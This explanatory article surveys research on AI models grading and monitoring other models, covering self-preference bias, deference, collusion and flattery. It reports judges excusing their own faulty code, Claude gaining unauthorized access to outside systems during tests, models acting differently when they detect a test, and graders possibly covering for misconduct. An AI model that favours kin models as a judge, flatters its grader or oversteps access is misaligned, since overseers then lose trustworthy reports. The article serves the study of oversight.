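# Deference and flattery when AI models grade or supervise other models

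## How AI models grade and supervise other AI models

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels the output of a language model. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge may grade output from a competitor's model, a closely related model or itself. Developers use AI judges because they cost less than human graders and can write out reasons for thousands of verdicts in the time a person needs for a few.

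These judges might overrate their own answers or defer to a model that sounds confident. During training, the model being judged might also drift towards whatever the judges happen to score well.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains the original question, one or more answers to it, and grading instructions. Some prompts also include a reference answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this helps most on factual questions, where the judge may not have the correct answer itself. The judge often writes out some reasoning before giving its verdict.

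Suppose an AI judge is grading answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" For a single score, the judge receives one answer and an instruction to rate it from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity, and it returns "8". For a choice between two answers, it receives answer A, which credits the lower density of ice, and answer B, which credits trapped air bubbles, and it returns "A". *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) represents this kind of judge as a function that maps an instruction *i* and two responses *r*ₘ and *r*ₙ to a selection, *m* or *n*. For a rubric check, the judge receives a list of criteria: the answer states that ice is less dense than liquid water, explains that water expands on freezing, and contains no false statement. The judge returns "yes, no, yes", which a program converts to two points out of three.

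These formats suit different tasks. Choosing between two answers only ranks them, so a judge can correctly pick the better one even when both are bad. A ranking is enough for collecting preferences, but grading a student's proof requires an absolute score, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out. Designers also combine formats. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), the judge assesses each criterion separately, and the results are then used to produce either a score from 1 to 5 or a preference between A and B.

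Judges also make errors that have nothing to do with favoritism. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that when a rubric lists the available scores with a description of each, models tend to pick options at particular positions in the list. Running the judge on a few shuffled orders reduced this error for most models. Researchers have to rule out such errors before they can attribute a judge's scores to favoritism.

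### What people use AI judges for

The oldest and most familiar use of a judge model is to compare other models. A researcher gives the same questions to several models, has the judge grade the answers, and ranks the models by average score or share of wins. If the judge is biased, the ranking is wrong, and people may choose the wrong model.

A biased judge does more damage when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used to rank models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the training process adjusts it to make highly scored answers more likely. The scores can come directly from a judge or from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people or AI raters prefer. Rubrics have become popular for reinforcement learning because, as Xu and colleagues note, they allow training on tasks where nobody can easily verify the answer. *Open Rubric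 System* (2026) describes rubrics as breaking overall quality into fine-grained criteria, and developers can then combine the results into one reward. A judge with a slight bias toward confident prose would distort a ranking a little, but thousands of training steps against the same judge could make confident prose the trained model's habitual style.

AI judges also review other models' conduct by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for signs of misbehavior. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude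 then reviewed those. The search found no other case of similar or worse severity. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review them all, so this finding depends heavily on how well Claude judges the conduct of other Claude models.

### Constitutional AI

Researchers have used AI feedback to train models since at least 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*). The usual method at the time relied on tens of thousands of human comparisons between pairs of answers. The team replaced the comparisons about harm with a short list of written principles and a model that applied them.

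In the first stage of the work, a model answered requests designed to draw out harmful replies, used a principle to criticize its own answers, and rewrote them. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the improved model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a separate feedback model received the conversation, one of 16 principles, and the answers as options A and B. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team recorded the probability the feedback model gave to each option, so the labels reflected how close each judgment was. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The team trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used its scores for reinforcement learning.

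Crowdworkers judged models trained with this method significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback. The method also produced an early example of a model tailoring its answers to its grader. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh towards some requests, or added stock reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues also wrote that AI supervision can keep working only if the supervisor's abilities grow along with those of the supervised model and the supervisor itself still has the intended goals.

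### An automated audit in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how far the use of AI models to grade and supervise other models has developed. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Much of the evidence about the model's character comes from what Anthropic calls an automated behavioral audit.

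The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. They cover attempts at misuse, routine work, and situations that give the model a chance to misbehave. An investigator model acts out a scenario with the target model. It can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, make up tool results, or connect the target to a real, isolated computer. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Anthropic runs about 4,100 such sessions for each model it tests. A judge model then reads each transcript and scores the target on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum score of 10 on each. The dimensions include deception of users, false claims to have finished a task, and "self-serving bias", meaning unprompted favorable treatment of the model itself or its developer.

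The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so it checks even a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda. Most scores are bound to be low, and Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret, so it uses them mainly to compare models. On overall misaligned behavior, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

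Mythos 5 was also the judge and one of the two investigators. The other investigator was a variant of Mythos 5 without safeguards. If Anthropic used the same judge for all the models, as a fair comparison would require, then Mythos 5 graded its own conduct and gave its successor better marks, so it at least did not crudely favor itself. Equal leniency toward every Claude model would be harder to notice, because it would leave their ranking unchanged while making them all look safer than they are. The card lists seven blind spots of the audit, including unrealistic scenarios and thin coverage of languages other than English. It does not list the fact that the judge and the target are both Claude models, though Anthropic tests separately for favoritism towards Claude's transcripts and found a small amount in Mythos 5.1.

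Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the card's alignment chapter against the company's internal discussions. The review described the draft as "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and included mild criticism of its omissions. Readers can't easily tell how much of the praise was deserved.

The audit continued with Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, this time with a figure for how often the target model reacts to being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined the transcripts, and a judge scored its findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the paper, cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of the direction or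 size of the resulting change in behavior.

### Favoring the graded model, and playing to the judge

An audit score can be too good because the judge graded the model too leniently, or because the model behaved in whatever way judges rate highly. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Leniency is the broadest term for a judge's behavior. A judge is lenient when it passes work or scores it more favorably than a stated reference standard warrants, for instance by approving code that fails its tests. Self-preference is narrower and means that a judge overrates its own output more than it overrates other models' output, so a judge that is equally generous to every model does not show self-preference. Deference means accepting another model's claim because of who makes it or how confidently it is made, beyond what the evidence supports. For example, a judge defers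 if it correctly marks an answer wrong and then reverses itself only because the other model insists.

Collusion, the most serious charge, means that a judge knowingly covers for a graded model against the instructions of the people who rely on the judge. For example, a judge might note in its private reasoning that a model deleted files without permission, then report that the session had no problems. Collusion is also the hardest charge to prove, because generous scores alone cannot show that a judge acted knowingly. Anthropic uses the word more loosely when it writes that favorable grading of similar models raises a "collusion risk".

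Flattery is agreement, praise or self-praise from the graded model that raises its score without improving its answer, such as a closing line that calls its own analysis rigorous and complete. When training rewards such lines, flattery becomes a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Training can reinforce these lines even if the model never reasons about its grader or why they score well.

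Much of the research behind these ideas concerns sycophancy towards human users, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong. A typical test asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and counts how often the model backs down. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025), argue that sycophancy implies an attempt to win a person's approval, and they found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behavior. They recommend plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when human perception isn't measured. The case for a plainer term is even stronger with an AI judge, because there may be no person to please. Experiments can show that certain wording raises the judge's score, so it is safest to define flattery between models by that effect, without assuming a motive.

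### Why a high score for oneself proves nothing

Suppose a judge model grades its own answers to 100 questions and another model's answers to the same questions. It gives itself an average of 8.2 out of 10 and the other model 7.4. The gap could come from bias, or the judge may have written better answers. Strong models often make strong judges, so many good judges would probably rank themselves near the top even if they were perfectly fair.

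To find out, one needs a second opinion on the same answers. Write *J* for the judge's average score and *R* for the average score under a reference standard. Then

self-preference = (*J* own − *R* own) − (*J* rival − *R* rival).

The formula subtracts how much the judge overrates the rival from how much it overrates itself. In each example below, the judge's scores are 8.2 and 7.4, and the reference scores are invented.

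| Reference score, own answers | Reference score, rival's answers | Self-preference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 7.4 | 0 | The judge's answers are better, and its scores are fair |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | +0.8 | The answers are equally good, and the judge favors its own |
| 7.2 | 6.4 | 0 | The judge is lenient by a full point, but to both models |
| 8.8 | 7.0 | −1.0 | The judge puts itself first and still underrates itself |

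The result depends on the reference, and there are three common choices. Human labels are the traditional one, but they vary with the instructions labelers receive. Bai and colleagues had at first asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless answer, and suspected that the workers had rewarded evasive replies as a result. For later tests, they told workers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both answers were equally harmless, which changed how the models compared.

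Researchers can test whether an AI judge favors its own answers in subjects like mathematics or programming, where correctness is not a matter of taste. They can collect 200 wrong answers by the judge and 200 by a rival model, and count how many the judge accepts. If it accepts 60 of its own and 30 of the rival's, better quality can't explain the difference, because all 400 answers are wrong. The cause still may not be favoritism, since a model that believes a false statement will tend both to write it and to accept it. The test also can't be used on most of the work people want AI to judge, such as essays or advice, because that work has no answer key.

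The remaining choice is an independent judge, usually a model from another developer. It is cheap to run and works on any task, but models learn from overlapping text and may miss the same errors. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Many users of AI judges typically report only how closely the judge's scores correlate with a reference metric. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues caution in *LLJ Cards* (2026) that this captures only one aspect of whether a measurement is valid. Correlation also detects favoritism poorly. If a judge added a full point to every answer's score, its correlation with human graders would not change, and if it added a few tenths only to its own answers, the correlation might barely fall.

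Some experiments use no reference and instead keep the text fixed while changing only the name attached to it. If a judge scores the same transcript higher under its own name than under a rival's, the name caused the difference, but the experiment does not show which score was right.

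## Whether judges overrate their own answers

### Early evidence

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, could not determine whether AI judges favor their own answers. It found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also compared how often six models won under AI judges and under human ones. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges also overrated some other models. The team drew no conclusion because it had little data and the differences were small. A controlled test would have required rewriting one model's answers in another's style without changing their quality,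 and the team saw no easy way to do that.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) changed the judge instead of the text. They suspected that judges prefer their own writing because they recognize it. Self-recognition here means only that a model can tell its own text from text by others, not that it has any notion of itself.

Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, as judges. Each judge saw two summaries of a news article, one its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the judge had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without any training for the task. The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. The two models' accuracy rose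 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it.

That result is suggestive, but the control experiments are hard to interpret. The team also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between the two measures. This rules out an effect peculiar to the recognition training, but it also means that training unrelated to recognition moved both measures together. Both measures depend on how confidently a model chooses between two options, so anything that makes a model more decisive might raise both.

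Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also didn't have people rate the summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved. The judges were inconsistent too. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

### Do judges simply like predictable text?

A judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

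The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of one tenth. Models write by choosing likely tokens, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. A judge that prefers predictable text would therefore favor its own answers by accident, and would favor another writer's answers just as much if they were written the same way.

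Wataoka and colleagues first measured how biased eight judges were, using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Their formula is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people did) − P(judge picks the rival's answer, when people did).

People preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's 1,960 times, and GPT-4 agreed in 94% of those cases. They preferred the rival's answer 278 times, and GPT-4 agreed in 42% of those. The difference gives GPT-4 a score of 0.52, the largest of the eight. A judge that agrees with people equally often in both situations scores 0. Three weaker models had negative scores, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

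The figure for GPT-4 is probably too high. If people pick the worse answer 5% of the time, because they rush or have unusual tastes, then about 100 of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, since it won so often. A perfectly fair judge would disagree with all of them. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 noted that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 started with the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, but both answers were good, so neither choice was clearly an error.

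To test the familiarity explanation, the team sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Most judges favored the more predictable answer, and several did so more strongly than people did. At a similar difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own text about as often as other models' text, which fits the explanation well. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Later work with better judges points against the familiarity explanation, as the results on rubrics below show.

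### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Judging summaries and chat answers is partly a matter of taste, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers: 500 mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU, and short programming tasks that can be checked by running the code. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, with each pair of answers shown in both orders.

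The team looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two quantities:

- legitimate self-preference = the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its answer was correct
- harmful self-preference = the share of the judge's wrong answers that it still preferred to a correct one

Suppose there are 200 such questions, and the judge is right on 150 and its opponent on 50. The judge votes for its own answer on 140 of the 150 and on 30 of the 50. Its legitimate self-preference is 140 out of 170, or 82%, and its harmful self-preference is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Both can be high at once because the first is a share of the judge's votes for itself and the second is a share of the questions it got wrong.

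When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strong models, preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. (The "72B" means 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and roughly indicates its size.) Models that were better at a task were also better judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. This harmful self-preference generally rose with a model's accuracy. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpreted this as overconfidence and warned that strong judges might dismiss better answers from other models.

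These results show that much of capable models' self-preference is deserved, but not that the harmful part depends on who wrote the answer. A model that got a problem wrong finds that problem difficult, so it may be a poor judge of anyone's answer to it.

### Comparison with a gold judgment

For open-ended tasks with no answer key, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three outside models as a reference. In each comparison the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 served as the "gold judgment". Their measure, the DBG score, is

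DBG = the judge's win rate under its own judging − its win rate under the gold judgment.

Each comparison has one winner, so a judge's vote for itself is also a vote against its rival. Subtracting the judge's gold win rate from the win rate it gave itself is therefore enough to measure how far it overrates itself. This correction can change the conclusion about a model. Qwen2.5-72B underrated itself by about two points against Llama-3.1-70B, awarding itself 52.3% of wins when the gold judgment gave it 54.5%. Without the correction, the 52.3% would look like a slight preference for itself.

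The gold judgment is only an approximation. On 100 instructions, human annotators gave Llama-3.1-70B a win rate of 63% against a smaller model from the same family, close to the 66% from the gold judgment. But the annotators and the gold judgment agreed on only 74 of the individual comparisons.

DBG scores are also hard to compare, because the same bias produces a much smaller score when the judge is far better or far worse than its opponent. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + *b*), where δ is how much better its answer actually is, *b* is its bias, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the sum to a probability. The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ). If *b* is 0.4 and the two answers are equally good, the judge's chance of picking its own rises from 50% to 60%. If δ is 3, the same bias raises it only from 95% to 97%.

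Small models seemed much more biased toward their own answers than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1, both against Llama-3.1-70B. However, a judge that picked winners at random would award itself half the wins. If its answers deserved only 8%, it would score 42 points without preferring its own answers. The DBG score doesn't separate random judging from self-preference, so it is a poor guide to whether model size reduces self-preference.

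### Judges that can't tell which answer is right

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem. They noticed that harmful self-preference, by definition, comes from questions the judge answered badly. On those questions the judge's verdicts may be close to guesswork, and some guesses will favor its own answer.

Suppose a judge has answered 100 questions wrongly, and another model has answered all of them correctly. In the first run, the judge compares its own wrong answer with the correct one and votes for its own on 45 questions. Earlier methods would measure harmful self-preference at 45%. In the second run, the researchers replace the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer and keep the correct one. The judge votes for the wrong answer on 40 questions. None of those votes can be self-preference, because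 neither answer is the judge's own. The remaining bias is 45 − 40 = 5 percentage points.

More formally, let *s*(*A*, *B*) be the probability that the judge prefers answer *A* to answer *B*. For each question the corrected measure is

Δ = *s*(own answer, reference answer) − *s*(stand-in's answer, reference answer),

where the stand-in is a model that also lost to the reference on that question. If several models qualify, their scores are averaged. A statistical test then checks whether the average of Δ is above zero. A judge that tosses coins gets 50% in both runs and a corrected score of zero.

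The correction measures only whether the judge does worse when the bad answer is its own, so it can be applied even to a poor judge. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same published answers for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the DBG score of 41.7 points. The model preferred its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, and its bias after the correction was −0.2 points.

The team repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those on news summaries, on questions with known answers and on open-ended tasks. The table gives simple averages over the judges in their published results. Each percentage covers only comparisons that the judge's own answer should have lost.

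| Task | Results | Preference for own losing answer | Excess over a stand-in's losing answer | Results with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 39% | 2 points | 2 |
| Programming | 11 | 33% | 4 points | 7 |
| MMLU exam questions | 11 | 49% | 7 points | 7 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | 5 points | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35% | 11 points | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −3 points | 1 |
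| News summaries | 4 | 48% | −21 points | 0 |

The correction removes most of what earlier work had counted as self-preference, but the amount left varies widely between judges. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B kept an excess of 23 points and Llama-3.1-8B had almost none. The correction also changed the order of the judges. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B had looked like one of the least biased, but it had the largest excess after the correction. On open-ended instructions, which the table leaves out, the average reduction was 79%, yet the small Gemma-2-9B kept an excess of 22 points against one opponent and 33 against another.

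#### What the 51% and 89.6% figures mean

Roytburg and colleagues write that only 51% of the initial findings remain statistically significant. Each finding covers one judge model on one dataset. The latest version of the paper lists 54 findings, based on 37,448 queries, and 28 of them keep a significant excess. The 51% is therefore a share of findings, not of questions or votes. A finding that loses significance may still contain a bias too small to detect with the available questions.

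The 89.6% is the average reduction in measured self-preference across the 50 findings outside news summaries. The reduction for each finding is the fall in self-preference divided by its original size. In the invented example, a fall from 45 to 5 percentage points is a reduction of 89%. The team attributes the remaining 10.4% to something beyond poor judging.

This average makes the bias look a little rarer than it is. When a judge prefers a stand-in's bad answers to its own, its reduction exceeds 100%. Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU went from 18.7 to −12.6 points, which counts as a 167% reduction and offsets judges whose bias persisted. The lay summary on the conference page of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* goes further, stating that the mark of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The paper's results don't support that wording, since the bias remains significant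 in about half of the findings.

#### How good are the stand-ins?

The correction works only if the stand-in's answer is about as bad as the judge's. Two answers that lose to the same reference answer can still differ in quality, especially on open-ended tasks, where an answer can lose narrowly or badly. This may explain the odd result for news summaries. The judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the stand-ins were mostly later models, such as DeepSeek-V3 for GPT-4. If the later models wrote better summaries even when they lost, a fair judge would favor them. The −21-point result therefore isn't good evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, though it does cast doubt on the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues reported.

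The match seems better for questions with known answers, where judges and their stand-ins had similar overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a stricter version that used only stand-ins that gave the same final answer as the judge. This helps separate favoritism from false belief, because a judge that believes a false conclusion should accept it equally whether it or the stand-in wrote it. In the stricter version, the excess averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU fell from 13 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, stayed at 12 for Qwen2.5-32B, and rose from 4 to 13 for Llama-3.3-70B.

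So favoring a mistaken conclusion does not fully explain the remaining bias of these larger models, which could still come from the reasoning or style leading up to that conclusion. The small number of questions is also a weakness. Strong models make few mistakes, so the corrected figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on just 20 questions.

### Rubrics with checkable criteria

A judge that checks one answer against a rubric, with no rival answer in view, might have less room for favoritism, particularly if every criterion is a matter of fact. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote answers and judged its own and the others'.

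Two of the three sets of tasks had criteria that a program could check. One consisted of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests in total, and each test became a criterion. The judges had to work out whether the code would pass each test without running it themselves.

Pombal and colleagues define a judge's overestimation rate for a model as

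overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as passed ÷ all criteria the model failed.

They then compare the judge's rate for itself with its average rate for models outside its own family:

self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for own answers ÷ average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers.

A judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. On the programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. These are some of the results:

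| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 point |

GPT-5's alarming ratio of 20 comes as much from its strictness with other models' code as from its leniency with its own. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself a larger advantage in percentage points than GPT-oss-120B did, but its ratio was much smaller only because it passed most bad code, whichever model wrote it. GPT-5's code also failed few tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its 337 failures, or about 2% of all the tests its code was given.

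#### Is GPT-5's bad code just harder to judge?

GPT-5 may have missed its own bugs because a strong programmer's mistakes are subtle and any judge would miss them. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the answers according to how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. In the hardest to judge of the four groups they compared, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. GPT-oss-120B's ratio dropped to 1.1 in that group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias on hard-to-judge code.

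They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, which is close to the stand-in method of Roytburg and colleagues. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to excuse its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, with a plausible range from 3 to 13. The bias is real for anyone using the scores, but its cause is less certain. GPT-5 may misread a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

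So checkable criteria don't remove self-preference. It looked weaker on simple instructions, where ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and only two judges were clearly above 1, but this is partly because some judges were too lenient to show much favoritism. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failed answers and 95.8% of those by unrelated models. Even if it had passed all of its own, its ratio could not have exceeded 1.05.

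Judges showed considerably more self-preference when choosing directly between two answers than when using a rubric on the same instructions, so rubrics do seem to help. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as a rubric.

#### Medical advice

The third set of tasks, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, many of which require judgment. There was no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models from different families as a reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model departed from this reference, then subtracted the judge's average departure for all models. GPT-5 favored itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The two Llama models, if anything, scored themselves more harshly than others, and the Claude models did not favor themselves by the ratio.

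A bonus of this size changes a ranking only when scores are close. GPT-5 led the reference ranking by eight points, so the bonus didn't affect its position. Several of the models behind it were within two or three points of each other, so a bonus of 4.6 would change their order. The estimate may be slightly low, because the reference included a vote from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference without OpenAI's models, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

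Self-preference also varied by subject, with judges more lenient toward their own answers on emergency referrals than on most other themes. This is concerning because a missed referral is among the worst mistakes a medical assistant can make.

#### Recognition and familiarity again

The same study offers the best comparison so far of the two explanations for self-preference. Nine of its judges were open models, so the team could calculate perplexity for them. If familiarity alone explained self-preference, the effect should disappear among texts that are about equally predictable. Within the most predictable quarter of the programming answers, the ratio was still 1.48. The corresponding ratios were 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for simple instructions.

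The team then asked each judge whether it had written each answer. For programming, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for those of its own that it failed to recognize, so judges were stricter with their unrecognized answers than with other models' work. The gap was smaller for medical advice, at 1.01 against 0.78, and simple instructions showed almost no gap.

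This favors recognition over familiarity, at least for code. But a quarter of all answers is a broad category, and a judge's own text may be the most predictable within it. Recognition could also be a by-product of approval, if a judge claims an answer as its own because it finds the answer convincing. Experiments that change only the name attached to a text can help separate the two.

### Are stronger judges fairer?

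The studies appear to contradict each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models, while Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more strongly. Separating the rate of harmful votes from their number resolves much of the disagreement.

In mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues list 71 questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong in these comparisons and 20 that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong. The small model preferred its own wrong answer 48% of the time and the large one 54%. The small model therefore cast about 34 bad votes and the large one about 11, so the large model is clearly the better judge. But the small model would have voted at least as often for another model's wrong answers. After the correction, it shows no self-preference, while the large model keeps an excess of 20 percentage points, or about four votes.

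The other results mostly fit this pattern. On MMLU, the corrected excess of the Qwen2.5 models rises steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest, and the two 70B Llama models have a larger excess than the two small ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code in the study by Pombal and colleagues and had by far the highest ratio. The exceptions include Qwen3-235B, which showed no bias on code, and the small Gemma models, which showed a lot of bias elsewhere. Reasoning before judging didn't reliably reduce the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on simple instructions, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

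A stronger judge is therefore a better choice for most purposes, but its remaining errors are less random. A weak judge's guesses partly cancel out over many comparisons, while an excess in favor of the judge's own answers does not. If a model deserves to lose 10% of its comparisons and has an excess of 20 percentage points on those, self-preference adds about two points to its win rate. That is too little to make a bad model look good, but it can change which of two nearly equal models ranks higher. All the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the excess has kept growing as models have become more capable.

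## Grading work that is labeled or presented as the grader's own

Most doubts about the results of Roytburg and colleagues concern how closely the stand-in's answer matched the judge's own. Other researchers avoid the need for a match by keeping the text the same and changing only its apparent author.

If a judge scores one transcript in two separate runs, once under each label, then

label effect = score when labeled as the judge's own − score when labeled as another model's.

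Both runs use the same transcript, so its quality, length and predictability cannot explain a difference in scores. Neither can the judge's general leniency or any false belief that leads it to accept a mistake. Judges give slightly different scores each time, so researchers average over many texts and repeated runs.

The method measures only the effect of information about the author that is stated or implied in the prompt. It can't detect favoritism that comes from a judge recognizing its own writing without a label, because the writing is the same in both runs.

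### Anthropic's test with a swapped author

Claude models score the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioral audits, so the company needs to know whether they grade other Claude models more leniently. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a test for this. A Claude model grades transcripts of an AI agent at work, and in some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributes the transcript to either Claude or another leading model, and the grader scores the safety of the agent's behavior on a ten-point scale. Anthropic measures bias by how much more lenient the scores are when the prompt names Claude.

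In reality, a small Claude model that was not among the graders produced all the transcripts. Anthropic chose it so that no grader would grade its own work. However, a grader that detected Claude's style might disregard a prompt that attributed the transcript to another developer's model, which would make the measured bias too small.

The results have gone up and down from model to model:

| Grader | Leniency toward transcripts labeled as Claude's |
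|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the prompt reminded the model that it was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Clear, 0.1 points |

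In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls this "self-recognition bias", although the prompt tells the model who the author is. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a bias that is unlikely to be due to chance. That bias could still be smaller than the one in Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic described as very marginal. The figures in the two cards may not be strictly comparable, since the later card describes all the transcripts as showing unacceptable behavior and the earlier one only some of them.

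For a grader whose job is to catch rare misconduct, the largest score changes matter more than the average change. An average increase of 0.1 points is negligible if Mythos 5.1 adds 0.1 to every transcript's score. But the average would be the same if the model graded 49 of 50 transcripts identically under both names and raised the fiftieth from 3 to 8, which could hide a serious violation.

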